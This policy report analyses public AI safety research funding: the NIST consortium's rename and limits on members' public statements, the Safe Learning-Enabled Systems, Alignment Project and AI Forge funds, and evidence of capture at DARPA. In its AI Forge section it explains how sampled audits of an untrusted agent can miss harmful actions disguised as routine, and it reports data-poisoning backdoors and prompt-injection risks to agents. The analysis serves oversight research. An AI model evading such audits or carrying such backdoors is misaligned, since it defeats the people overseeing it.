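| What outsiders see | Better equipment, once it is on sale | Often only the managing firm's name | Occasional summaries |

SEMATECH's fourteen members were reluctant to show one another how they made chips. An AI laboratory is even less likely to describe a dangerous weakness in its newest model to 280 organisations, including its rivals. NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, handles such matters through separate agreements with developers. The consortium is left with subjects that members can safely discuss in a large group, such as vocabulary, templates and test methods.

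The lack of money also affects who does the work. A large company can assign several people to a consortium project, while a small nonprofit has to take staff time from work it has funding for. The members who benefit least commercially may therefore contribute least, even when they know the most about the risks.

### From safety to adoption

The consortium began with five subjects: synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, model safety and security, and managing the risks of generative AI. It closed to new applicants in January 2024 and was still closed when NIST updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) in June 2025. The White House then recommended in its AI Action Plan that the consortium help develop a science of measuring AI.

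On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name, making it the NIST AI Consortium, and invited new members. It said the group would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) cited the Action Plan and President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

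The change is clearer in the expertise NIST wants from members. The 2023 list included AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and "socio-technical methodologies", none of which are on the October 2026 joining page. NIST kept measurement, governance, explainability and interpretability, and added security vulnerabilities.

The work itself has changed less than the lists suggest. There are six task groups:

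- One is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing whether an AI system does what its designers intended. NIST will pass them to the private bodies that set standards.
- A second is developing tools for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a NIST programme that shares the initials ARIA with the British agency.
- A third is identifying gaps in the science of evaluation.
- A fourth is working with IARPA on BENGAL, its programme on language-model failures.
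- A fifth is writing templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- The last, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, covers the evaluation of AI models in relation to chemical and biological security.

An AI safety researcher could do useful work in any of these groups. The clearest loss is that red-teaming no longer has its own group, although BENGAL covers models' susceptibility to attack. NIST can also change the list of groups again, since it makes the consortium's activities subject to current government priorities.

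### What members may say

Members must sign an amended CRADA, which limits their public statements about the consortium to one set paragraph. The paragraph states that the member is working with NIST on a new measurement science for AI, and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, "any further public statements should not be made," and NIST will act if it learns of any. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of any outside articles, such as op-eds, to review and clear.

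The fixed description stops a company from using its membership to suggest that the government has approved its product, but a rule against claiming endorsement would have been enough. The actual rule also seems to prevent members from reporting that their task group has done nothing for six months, or that they disagree with a draft. NIST doesn't make clear whether the clearance rule covers every article about AI or only those that mention the consortium, and a cautious organisation may assume it covers them all.

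FAS and the Institute for Progress, which both publish proposals for federal AI research, were among the consortium's first members. If they signed the amendment, the same limits apply when they write about the consortium, one of the main federal examples of what they propose. University scientists who join also have to ask whether the limits affect publishing research done with a task group.

### What the consortium has produced

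FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This claim is slightly overstated, because NIST had published accounts of at least two events.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes a meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024, ten months after the consortium's launch. Members presented a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI. They also discussed how to evaluate whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the difficulty of protecting models from deliberate misuse. NIST describes the topics but gives few of the findings.

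In January 2025 about 140 experts met to discuss the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers and programs that run code. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, describes seven ways of classifying such tools and develops two of them. The first sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act.

The second sorts them by what the agent is allowed to change and whether it can trust its surroundings. An agent that only searches a company's own files is safest. One that reads the open web but changes nothing may meet hidden instructions from an attacker, but can do only limited damage by following them. An agent that operates a whole computer while connected to the web may meet the same instructions and can do more damage. This gives developers a common way to describe their systems and could make incident reports easier to compare. It took seven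 months to publish, and the participants did not settle on a single classification. NIST offered it for comment and gave no evidence that anyone had adopted it.

FedScoop's broader complaint is fair, because outsiders can't easily tell what the consortium is doing. In 2023 NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". The joining page now has almost the same sentence without those words, and says that NIST will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. The law on CRADAs also lets an agency withhold some results from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. An evaluator would need the members' list to follow every project from its start, as the Potomac Institute did with DARPA's 1991 programmes.

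NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. The most interesting public sign of activity since then is its plan, reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, to set up Task Group 8 on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents. Organisations that build and test highly capable agents would discuss how to respond when something goes wrong. The subject is close to Redwood's control research, which suggests that safety work can return to the consortium under another name. NIST has set no deadlines for the measures in the road map.

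Companies contribute much more when a consortium has something they want. In October 2026 the White House announced that eleven companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission Consortium. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they get national laboratories and universities using the companies' products. Participants also have a chance at federal money, since large teams applying for a $293 million Genesis funding call had to include a private partner.

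An AI safety consortium could ask for credits and access to models on similar terms. But companies have much less commercial reason to help scientists find faults in their products than to help scientists use them. A sponsor would do better to make the contribution a condition of membership, as SEMATECH did with its fees, and to have someone other than the contributors decide which researchers receive it.

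## Shared funds for university research, from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems to AI Forge

In a shared fund, several sponsors pay for one set of projects, and the researchers who win the money don't have to contribute any of their own. NIST's consortium, by contrast, asks organisations to work together without paying them. Universities have had three notable shared funds for AI safety research. NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has led the Alignment Project, with companies, charities and other governments, since 2025. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026, following a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan.

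Sponsors pool money because each has something the others lack. A charity can interest an agency in a subject early, the agency already has reviewers and legal staff, and AI companies have models and computing power. Pooling raises the question of how much sponsors should influence which projects win.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 with $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote at the time that the call had taken a year to negotiate. Measuring the programme's speed from the date of the call leaves out that year.

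From then on it ran much like an ordinary NSF competition, with peer review. Teams could request up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four.

However, NSF was unusually strict about the subject. Applicants had to show how a whole system would stay safe in conditions its designers had not expected, and a high score on a standard test was not enough. NSF also excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary job, such as helping a driverless car recognise pedestrians more reliably, which every company building such cars already works on. This was a sensible response to the difficulty, which Gan describes, of telling safety research from research on making models more capable, though reviewers still had to judge this from the applicants' own descriptions of their work.

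NSF announced the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023, about eight months after the call for proposals. Many of the projects dealt with vehicles, robots and other physical systems, probably because the sponsors had planned most of the programme before ChatGPT appeared.

One funded team, at the University of Virginia, trained simulated drivers to provoke collisions with a self-driving car in a simplified simulation of a two-lane highway. These drivers caused a crash more than 90% of the time, whether the car followed hand-written rules or had learned to drive. The team then retrained the car on its failures, which cut its collision rate by 26%. Because the simulation was simplified and the retrained car still crashed often against these drivers, the work fell far short of the evidence of safety NSF had asked for.

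A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used its award partly for language models. It built a detector for invented answers from a model's internal activity on ordinary questions, without needing anyone to mark the answers true or false. On a test built around common misconceptions, the detector had an AUC of about 0.79, compared with 0.81 for one trained on marked answers. The method is useful because marking answers is slow and expensive. The group had several other sponsors, so only part of the credit belongs to this programme.

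NSF has not published an evaluation of the programme, though its public database summarises each award and lists many of the resulting papers. It held a second competition, with a deadline in January 2024, and made more awards that year. It does not appear to have held a third, but four-year projects from the second round will run until 2028.

### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a charity that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million of cloud computing.

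Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. AISI wanted help with this from people outside machine learning, including cryptographers, economists and cognitive scientists. A game theorist, for example, might study whether a human judge reaches the truth more often when two AI systems are rewarded for exposing errors in each other's arguments. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funded little work of this kind.

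The British government named the first 60 projects, in eight countries, in February 2026, less than seven months after the launch. More than 800 teams had applied, so about one in thirteen succeeded. By then OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million. Divided among the first 60 projects, that would average £450,000 each, though some of the money may be for later rounds.

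OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and said the money would pay for projects AISI had already vetted and would not affect the selection. This is a good way for a company to support research on its own products, because it cannot favour the proposals it finds more comfortable. AISI also took advice from outside scientists, including Shafi Goldwasser, who proved a result about undetectable backdoors.

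The government planned a second round for summer 2026. In October it promised AISI as a whole another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but AISI also tests leading models before release, so outside researchers may receive only a small part of the money.

The funded projects are less than a year old, which is too soon for much in the way of results.

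### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. It has not named the companies. The participants agreed on the problems the programme should tackle, and on 1 June 2026, 313 days after the Action Plan, DARPA published the outcome in *AI Forge*, a report with 15 research challenges. DARPA said it had also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities would do the research but, by DARPA's account, took no part in the workshop. The companies' influence on the agenda also carries risks.

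Military users need AI that can work safely with old equipment, pass strict certification and act faster than a person can supervise. DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge adds that some research needs both the scale of a company and the patience of a university, and is hard to do in either alone.

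The argument is convincing for certification, since few civilian customers need a model that can pass a military review. It is weaker for problems such as keeping AI agents within secure limits. The Straits Times reported that security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had increased the pressure on governments to regulate. Such incidents and the prospect of regulation give companies their own reasons to pay for better containment.

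NSF described the aim more broadly in its announcement, where Erwin Gianchandani, who runs its technology directorate, said the programme would link the companies' advances and the universities' research with uses the intelligence agencies had identified. Officials in that directorate, who also manage X-Labs, are responsible for NSF's part in AI Forge, whereas the computer science directorate ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

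Universities had three weeks to respond to DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026). Each could send one document of up to eight pages, authorised by a vice president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA would not read responses from individual professors. It asked each university to rank the three subjects by interest. It also asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of winning it and, if not, what usually caused the delay. This was a shrewd question, because a university's lawyers can take long enough over a contract to cancel the time saved by a fast funding decision.

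The nearly 130 responses DARPA received are weak evidence of the urgent national demand it took them to prove, because responding committed a university to nothing and might help it get funding. The institutions that joined included MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, but Stanford and Princeton were not among the 129 listed on the programme's website in August.

### What the challenges cover

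DARPA wants interpretability research to help operators predict when a system will fail and find out why. Many current methods show only that some feature accompanied a decision, whereas DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Another challenge concerns AI agents that fail only after many steps, when investigators cannot see inside the model. An investigator might replay the episode many times, changing one early event each time, until the failure disappears. Other challenges cover automatically generated explanations, which may be fluent but wrong.

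DARPA uses "control" for any technique that makes an AI system reliably do what people intend, which is broader than Redwood Research's use of the term. DARPA mentions two central problems of AI safety that alignment researchers have studied for years. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or a model may learn an aim that matches theirs during training but leads it to do the wrong thing in a new situation. DARPA mostly discusses these problems in terms of military missions.

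One control challenge does adopt Redwood's assumption that a model may be hostile. It calls for secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an untrusted agent can do. Checking every action before it happens would be safest but slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a job and each check takes two seconds, checking them all adds about five and a half hours, while checking only the 100 most dangerous adds a little over three minutes.

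The other 9,900 actions could go through immediately, with an auditor checking a random 5% afterwards. If 20 of the 9,900 are harmful, the auditor has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. If only one is harmful, the chance is 5%, and the audit would come after the harm. This approach therefore depends heavily on sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and an agent attempting to escape would try to make a dangerous action look routine.

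In adversarial robustness, DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee clean training data for a model that learns from much of the internet. Researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit the damage from bad data, and for tests that reveal a backdoor's effects when nobody can find its source. This change of approach is reasonable after TrojAI's detectors failed on language models. Another challenge is to keep groups of AI agents working together when an attacker has taken over some of them, which is part of one of the neglected problems in Kraprayoon's memo.

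DARPA has set no numerical targets for any of the 15 challenges. It says it will judge the programme partly by new techniques and partly by whether it leaves behind a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks. Whether a partnership is "durable" is much harder to measure than how many people use a benchmark, especially while funding continues.

### How a university applies

Riverside Research, a nonprofit that also does defence research and grew out of a laboratory at Columbia University, administers the awards. GovSignals, a software company, runs the website and the application system, and its *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure.

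Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. If it submits two, the reviewers read only the first that follows the rules. A group with a way to trace an agent's mistakes would therefore have to compete with a group at the same university that has a defence against poisoned data. The university has to hold this contest before applying and sign a letter endorsing the winner. The losing group can still join another university's team.

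The limit reduces the number of proposals DARPA's reviewers must read, but it moves the first round of selection to university administrators, who may not be experts in AI. It also gives Berkeley, which has several strong groups, the same single entry as a university with only one strong group. If all 129 universities had applied in the first cycle, each challenge would have received fewer than nine abstracts on average.

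The abstract can be up to five pages long, not counting several attachments, including the cost estimate, the references and the main researchers' CVs. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the programme's Governing Council, which picks a smaller group for a pitch day. A leader or co-leader of each team must present the project there, in person if possible, and the university generally pays for the trip. The council then makes the final choice.

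GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors but not which of them sit on the council. Nine are parts of the Pentagon, such as the Army, US Cyber Command and DARPA, and two represent the intelligence agencies. The only civilian sponsors are NSF and the testing centre now called CAISI. A council drawn from these sponsors would know what military users need, but would have less reason to choose a project that mattered mainly to hospitals or schools. GAO found that working with likely users helped DARPA get its results to them.

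After the council chooses the winners, Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each team, which then has twelve months to do the work and demonstrate its results to the council. GovSignals mentions no intermediate milestones, although individual subcontracts may contain some. A year leaves little time to stop a weak project and give the money to someone else.

### Who can take part

The leader and any co-leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can join a team, even as its technical lead, but they and any permanent residents must each file a written justification, a DARPA form and two identity documents. DARPA must approve every foreign participant before the pitch stage.

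These rules are much looser than those for SABER, where participants need a security clearance. They still matter in American computer science, where more than half of new doctorates go to people on temporary visas. A young professor on a work visa may be unable to lead a project, however good the idea. A team that depends on several foreign students has to finish their paperwork before it knows whether it will be funded.

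The rules also exclude national laboratories, other federally funded research centres, and the laboratories that universities run for the military, known as university-affiliated research centres. Some of the country's most experienced military AI teams work at these institutions. In June, DARPA had asked universities to list any agreements with affiliated centres that could provide engineers for large computing experiments. The first call then barred the centres, so a university that had planned to rely on one had to find engineers elsewhere.

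Companies and consultants can take part as partners if Riverside Research approves. A nonprofit such as Redwood Research could presumably join that way, but it could not lead a project on AI control, a subject it helped create. Of the three funds, AI Forge has the narrowest entry rules.

### Money, models and computing

DARPA first suggested project budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or more, then capped first-cycle awards at $1.5 million. The cap includes the university's overhead, which pays for buildings and administration and commonly adds 50–60% to direct costs. At 55%, a team receiving the full amount would have about $970,000 to spend. That could pay for about four postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students for a year, plus part of several professors' time.

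Few laboratories can recruit nine people for a twelve-month job, so the money suits those that can move people from other projects. GovSignals advises that teams be more or less final by the time of the award. The leader must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project.

Applicants estimate the computing power and model use they need, but those costs don't come out of the $1.5 million. This is one of the programme's best features, because experiments on large models can cost as much as the salaries of the people who design them, and a single cap would make teams choose between the two. The programme sets no fixed limit on the computing each project can request, so reviewers have to judge whether each estimate is realistic. The sponsors have not said whether AI companies will donate the models and computing or the government will buy them.

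The type of access may matter more than the amount. In the first cycle, teams were to use cloud services and could request credits to run companies' models. Such credits normally let researchers send questions to a model and read the answers, which is enough to trace an agent's failures from outside or test attacks. Researchers looking for the internal mechanism behind a decision need the model's parameters. Companies guard these closely, so researchers may have to work on a freely downloadable model instead. DARPA promises access to "frontier-scale compute and models" without specifying what kind of access.

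In October the Pentagon and NSF agreed to cooperate on several programmes. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, lists AI Forge among them at $40 million. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* gives the same sum. Neither article gives the number of years it covers or each sponsor's share.

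If computing comes from another budget, $40 million would pay for 26 projects at the first cycle's cap, before subtracting Riverside Research's costs. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, and at eight the money would last a little over three years. With two cycles a year and 129 applicants in each, about 3% of abstracts would win, less than half the success rate of the Alignment Project. A five-page abstract takes little work to write, but a university that loses four times in a row may stop holding its internal contest.

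### A second cycle before any announced awards

GovSignals' *AI Forge* lists the first cycle as closed. The programme's website showed no active projects in August, and neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced an award by early December, 187 days after the launch and 500 days after the Action Plan. Some teams may already have won and be negotiating subcontracts. The delay would be unremarkable for an ordinary NSF grant, but AI Forge was supposed to be fast.

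The sponsors have meanwhile published challenges for a second cycle. DARPA had promised to revise the list every six months because the field changes so quickly. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* now gives nine challenges in four areas:

- Interpretability covers detecting failures early enough to act, and establishing what caused them.
- Control covers keeping agents within their authority, steering them as goals change, and supervising AI that does research by itself.
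- Adversarial robustness covers keeping a system useful while attackers adapt, and recovering after a break-in.
- Assurance covers checking scientific results that are beyond human experts, and keeping the evidence for a system's reliability up to date.

Much of the new assurance area covers existing subjects. In June, DARPA had put the checking of AI-generated science in the interpretability area, where it fitted badly, and evidence for reliability in the control area. The work on keeping such evidence current also resembles DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

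Fewer, broader challenges should mean more competition for each one. Groups of agents and poisoned training data had challenges of their own in June but do not appear in any of the nine headings, though they may still fit under robustness. GovSignals tells unsuccessful applicants that they can apply again with revised ideas that match the new challenges, so a team that spent the summer on a multi-agent proposal may have to rewrite it around a different problem.

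The schedule has slipped too. In late November the website still listed 23 October as the publication date for the next timetable. A delay of a month or so does little harm, though universities need time to run internal competitions and prepare foreign researchers' forms before they can apply.

### The three funds side by side

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
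| Who pays | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | British government, other governments, companies and charities | DARPA and NSF |
| Announced money | $20 million | £27 million | $40 million |
| Who chooses | NSF, after peer review | AISI, with outside advisers | Governing Council |
| Largest award | $1.5 million | £1 million | $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Project length | Up to four years | Varies | 12 months |
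| Models and computing | Researchers arrange their own | Cloud credits from Amazon | Promised on top of the award |
| Call to first announced awards | About eight months | Under seven months | None after six months |

£27 million is roughly $36 million, so the sums are closer than they look. The big difference is how quickly researchers have to spend the money. The largest award from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems comes to $375,000 a year, a quarter of the yearly rate in AI Forge. An NSF award could support a doctoral student for most of a degree, while a DARPA award could pay for several people to build a testing tool quickly. A mathematician trying to prove something about AI systems would benefit little from a team of ten and a twelve-month deadline.

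Peer review hasn't made the other two funds noticeably slower so far. NSF took eight months with a conventional process, and AISI took less than seven with more than 800 applications. If AI Forge is faster in later cycles, the short abstracts and standard subcontracts will probably be a bigger reason than the council.

AI Forge has the clearest rules on sharing results. Its projects count as fundamental research, the government's term for work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software and covers the contributors' patents. In June, DARPA had required universities to share inventions only with the other participants, and had preferred open licences without requiring them. The change helps researchers at universities that did not join and removes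 one of the points university lawyers usually argue about.

Open licences also bring back the free-rider problem, so DARPA offers companies other benefits, including credibility with national security customers, access to university talent and a chance to help shape how the government verifies AI systems.

Publishing everything limits AI Forge's research on adversarial robustness, because it rules out the secret work on particular military systems that DARPA does in SABER. AI Forge teams will have to study attacks in general, on systems that anyone may examine, and others will have to test whether the same attacks work on a particular drone.

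## Capture by contractors, companies and political leaders

AI Forge pays universities to work on problems that eight AI companies and a group of defence and intelligence officials helped to choose. Their involvement may be sensible, since they see AI systems fail, but it may also be capture, the steering of public research money towards the interests of those who receive it, advise on it or hold political power over it. Researchers and contractors can win awards through ties to the officials who grant them. Companies can shape the list of questions before anyone applies. Political leaders can redirect research to suit their own aims.

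Ties between an agency and outside researchers don't prove capture on their own, since the agency may depend on them. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, which draws on more than fifty interviews, presents DARPA managers' close ties with researchers as the way the agency steers a technology. An agency that banned such ties would lose much of what the ARPA model is supposed to offer.

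### Do managers favour their old employers?

The most detailed evidence about ties at DARPA comes from *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025). The three Brandeis University researchers used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, then matched them to managers' careers, patents and Pentagon contracts. Each of their 8,139 observations covers one recipient on one project under one manager in one year. They mark the draft as preliminary and not for circulation, so the numbers may change, but Ebrahimi links to it from her public website as her main paper for the academic job market.

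The researchers call a recipient "connected" if a DARPA programme manager who funds it used to work or study there. Their example is Kitware, the software company that now leads the testing in AIQ. Matt Turek worked at Kitware from 2007 to 2017, then joined DARPA and managed a project that paid the company in 2018. Kitware then counts as connected on every project that starts later, even if the new manager has never worked there. The researchers don't suggest that Turek did anything improper.

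| | Connected recipients | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 2012–16 | 127 | 1,372 |
| Average funding, 2012–16 | $19.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Number, 2017–19 | 145 | 910 |
| Average funding, 2017–19 | $15.9 million | $4.6 million |

Part of this gap exists because connected recipients include large organisations that work on many projects at once. After adjusting for the year, the manager and the type of programme, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that connected recipients got about 28% more money per project each year. Also adjusting for earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding made little difference.

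Connected recipients also applied for about twice as many patents as the others, and those patents drew nearly three times as many citations. Many of these patents had nothing to do with DARPA, so the researchers counted only patents in a project's industry for the 4,478 observations where they knew that industry. The advantage shrank to about 1.2 times as many applications and 1.5 times as many citations.

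A manager might favour an old employer out of cronyism, because of its good public record, or because the manager knows something about it that the record doesn't show. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue mainly for inside knowledge. They reason that cronyism alone should not produce better results, and the advantage remained after they adjusted for past performance. Organisations did not outperform on projects already under way when the tie appeared, which suggests that they weren't simply better all round. The advantage was also clearest among private companies, which disclose the least about themselves.

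Secret military work may never lead to a patent, so the researchers also looked at later Pentagon contracts. Connected recipients won 11–26% more of these contracts in the relevant industry, but the contracts were not significantly larger once the researchers adjusted for past performance.

### Why better results don't rule out favouritism

This is a good argument against the crudest cronyism, in which managers give money to former employers that can't do the work, but a much weaker one against favouritism in close decisions.

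Suppose a manager can fund four projects. Her old employer proposes three, which would produce 10, 8 and 2 patents, and strangers propose three that would produce 5, 5 and 4. An impartial manager would choose the projects worth 10, 8, 5 and 5, for a total of 28 patents. A biased one might fund all three of her old employer's projects and one stranger's project worth 5, for a total of 25. The old employer's projects would still average 6.7 patents against the stranger's 5, so the tie would look beneficial even though favouritism had reduced the total by three. Researchers could detect this only by following the rejected proposals, which DARPA's payment records don't include.

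The extra money may also explain the extra patents, since the main comparisons don't adjust for the size of the current grant. Where the researchers knew the industry, connected recipients got about 23% more money per project and applied for roughly 20% more relevant patents. The higher number of citations is harder to explain this way.

The data also have problems. The researchers matched patents to projects by industry, so a large company's patent can count even if DARPA paid for none of the work behind it. In the draft, payments to connected and other recipients add up to $15.0 billion, but the percentages for the largest recipients imply a total of $11.3 billion, perhaps because some payments appear under more than one manager.

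Thirty organisations ranked among DARPA's top twenty recipients at some point in the period, and together they received about 52% of the money. Raytheon BBN got $883 million, Lockheed Martin $723 million and MIT $395 million. The most worrying result is that connected recipients in the top twenty received far more money but were no better at innovating than the average recipient outside it. Under Ebrahimi and colleagues' test for capture, better results among connected recipients outside the top twenty than inside it would imply "problematic capture", and they found that pattern.

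The researchers still treat this as further support for inside knowledge, since ties were associated with better results among the smaller recipients. Managers may be good at spotting small firms they know, while large contractors keep winning for other reasons, such as lobbying, security clearances or the ability to build an aircraft. To use managers' knowledge without concentrating money as DARPA does, an AI safety programme could limit the share that any one organisation receives, though nobody has tested such a limit at DARPA.

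### Recusal, and a director who broke the rules

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests. Ethics rules normally keep them out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises their involvement. Managers on loan to DARPA, as Kathleen Fisher was from Tufts, pose a particular difficulty because the lending institution is still their employer.

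DARPA used to bar managers on loan from other institutions from all work involving their home institution. In April 2010, Pentagon ethics lawyers accepted a narrower rule, which only bars these managers from evaluating their institution's proposals, recommending funding for them or managing a programme that has an agreement with it. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked for an investigation the following year. POGO (2011) cited reports that a senior official had called the agency's new interpretation of the rules more "realistic", and wondered whether it partly explained why DARPA was approving proposals faster.

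The Pentagon's auditors found nothing wrong with the change. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Ethics Program Met Federal Government Standards* (2013), a report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, covers the ethics records of 40 of 204 senior employees. The records included 53 documents for managing conflicts of interest, mostly notices in which an employee withdrew from dealing with a company. In nine cases a supervisor had to decide whether an apparent conflict mattered. Supervisors replaced the employee in five cases and let the employee continue in four, judging that the government's need for that person outweighed the concern.

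The auditors also rejected a claim that DARPA had favoured BAE Systems, finding no undue influence on the company's contracts. The complainant had counted at least eight people from BAE or a company it bought who became DARPA managers or leaders between 2002 and 2010, and said they later returned to senior posts at BAE. The finding is reassuring, but the 40 employees were not a statistical sample, and the system relies on employees to disclose their own interests.

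A second audit that year, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Improvements Needed at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2013), was less favourable. It covered 36 contracts worth about $426 million and found that DARPA staff had not consistently followed the required scientific review process before awarding them. Without a proper review, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a manager chose a contractor on expert judgement or as a favour.

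The best-documented breach involved Regina Dugan, DARPA's director from 2009 to 2012. She had earlier founded RedXDefense, which developed equipment for finding explosives, partly with DARPA money. Computerwoche reported that, by POGO's calculation, the company had received about $6 million from the agency, including $1.75 million after she became director. Dugan said she had recused herself from decisions that affected the company's income.

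In the Department of Defense's *Report of Investigation*, the inspector general concluded that Dugan had used her position to endorse RedX. She had briefed senior officials on how to defeat roadside bombs, using slides, a slogan and test results from the company's sales presentations. The investigators did not substantiate the other allegations. They found no evidence that she had asked anyone to consider RedX or that the briefings had brought it new revenue. Dugan replied that she had followed ethics advice and had never explicitly endorsed the company.

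The DARPA director had left for Google by the time the investigators finished, so they recommended no action against her. The Pentagon took another 15 months to release the report, according to Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014). Her recusal covered the company's contracts but not her influence over what officials thought the military needed.

### When companies help choose the questions

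AI companies can have the same kind of influence without breaking any rule. Sponsors ask for their advice because the companies have seen failures that nobody outside has. To tell expertise from capture, an outsider could compare the companies' suggestions with the published call and with independent scientists' own list of research questions. It would be a sign of capture if calls repeatedly left out questions whose answers could cost the companies money.

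In 1971 the US National Institute of Dental Research launched a programme to end tooth decay within a decade. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later compared the programme's first call for proposals with sugar industry documents. They found that 78% of an industry submission had gone directly into the call, and that the initial priorities omitted research that could have harmed the industry. The industry benefited from this omission, even if the research the programme funded was sound.

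A 2018 review of 36 studies from several fields likewise found that companies favoured research on things they could sell, and that internal documents showed some industries promoting topics that supported their legal and political positions.

The best evidence on how sponsorship affects results comes from drug research. A 2017 Cochrane review of many earlier comparisons found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than others to report that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies were no worse in quality by the usual measures. Part of the difference may be that companies choose to test treatments they already have reason to think will work. They can also choose an easy comparison, such as a rival drug at too low a dose. A sponsor of AI safety tests could similarly choose weak attacks to test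 a model against.

Nobody can yet make the sugar comparison for AI Forge, because DARPA has not published what each company suggested. Some of its challenges, such as containing a hostile agent or finding out why a model failed, are awkward for AI developers, which counts against the companies having written the list to suit themselves. Stronger evidence would be a challenge on whether developers' published safety tests predict how their models behave once customers use them.

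Companies shouldn't get to choose the research questions just because nobody else has frontier models, which is the usual argument for involving them. Their models are a reason to have them as suppliers. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that set terms for access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Neither company had to help design a grant programme for the institute to get these agreements.

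Companies can also influence research by controlling access to their models. A developer could approve requests from friendly laboratories quickly and delay those from critical ones, and nobody could tell from the published results. A sponsor could check for this by recording every request, the company's answer and how long it took. The sponsor could also have its own staff allocate access, so that a company wouldn't know in advance which researchers would use its model.

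### Political instructions

In early March 2025, NIST sent members of its AI consortium a revised research agreement. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST told scientists working with the AI Safety Institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had strongly encouraged them to find and address discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. The revision followed President Trump's January order against "ideological bias" in AI. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners by April.

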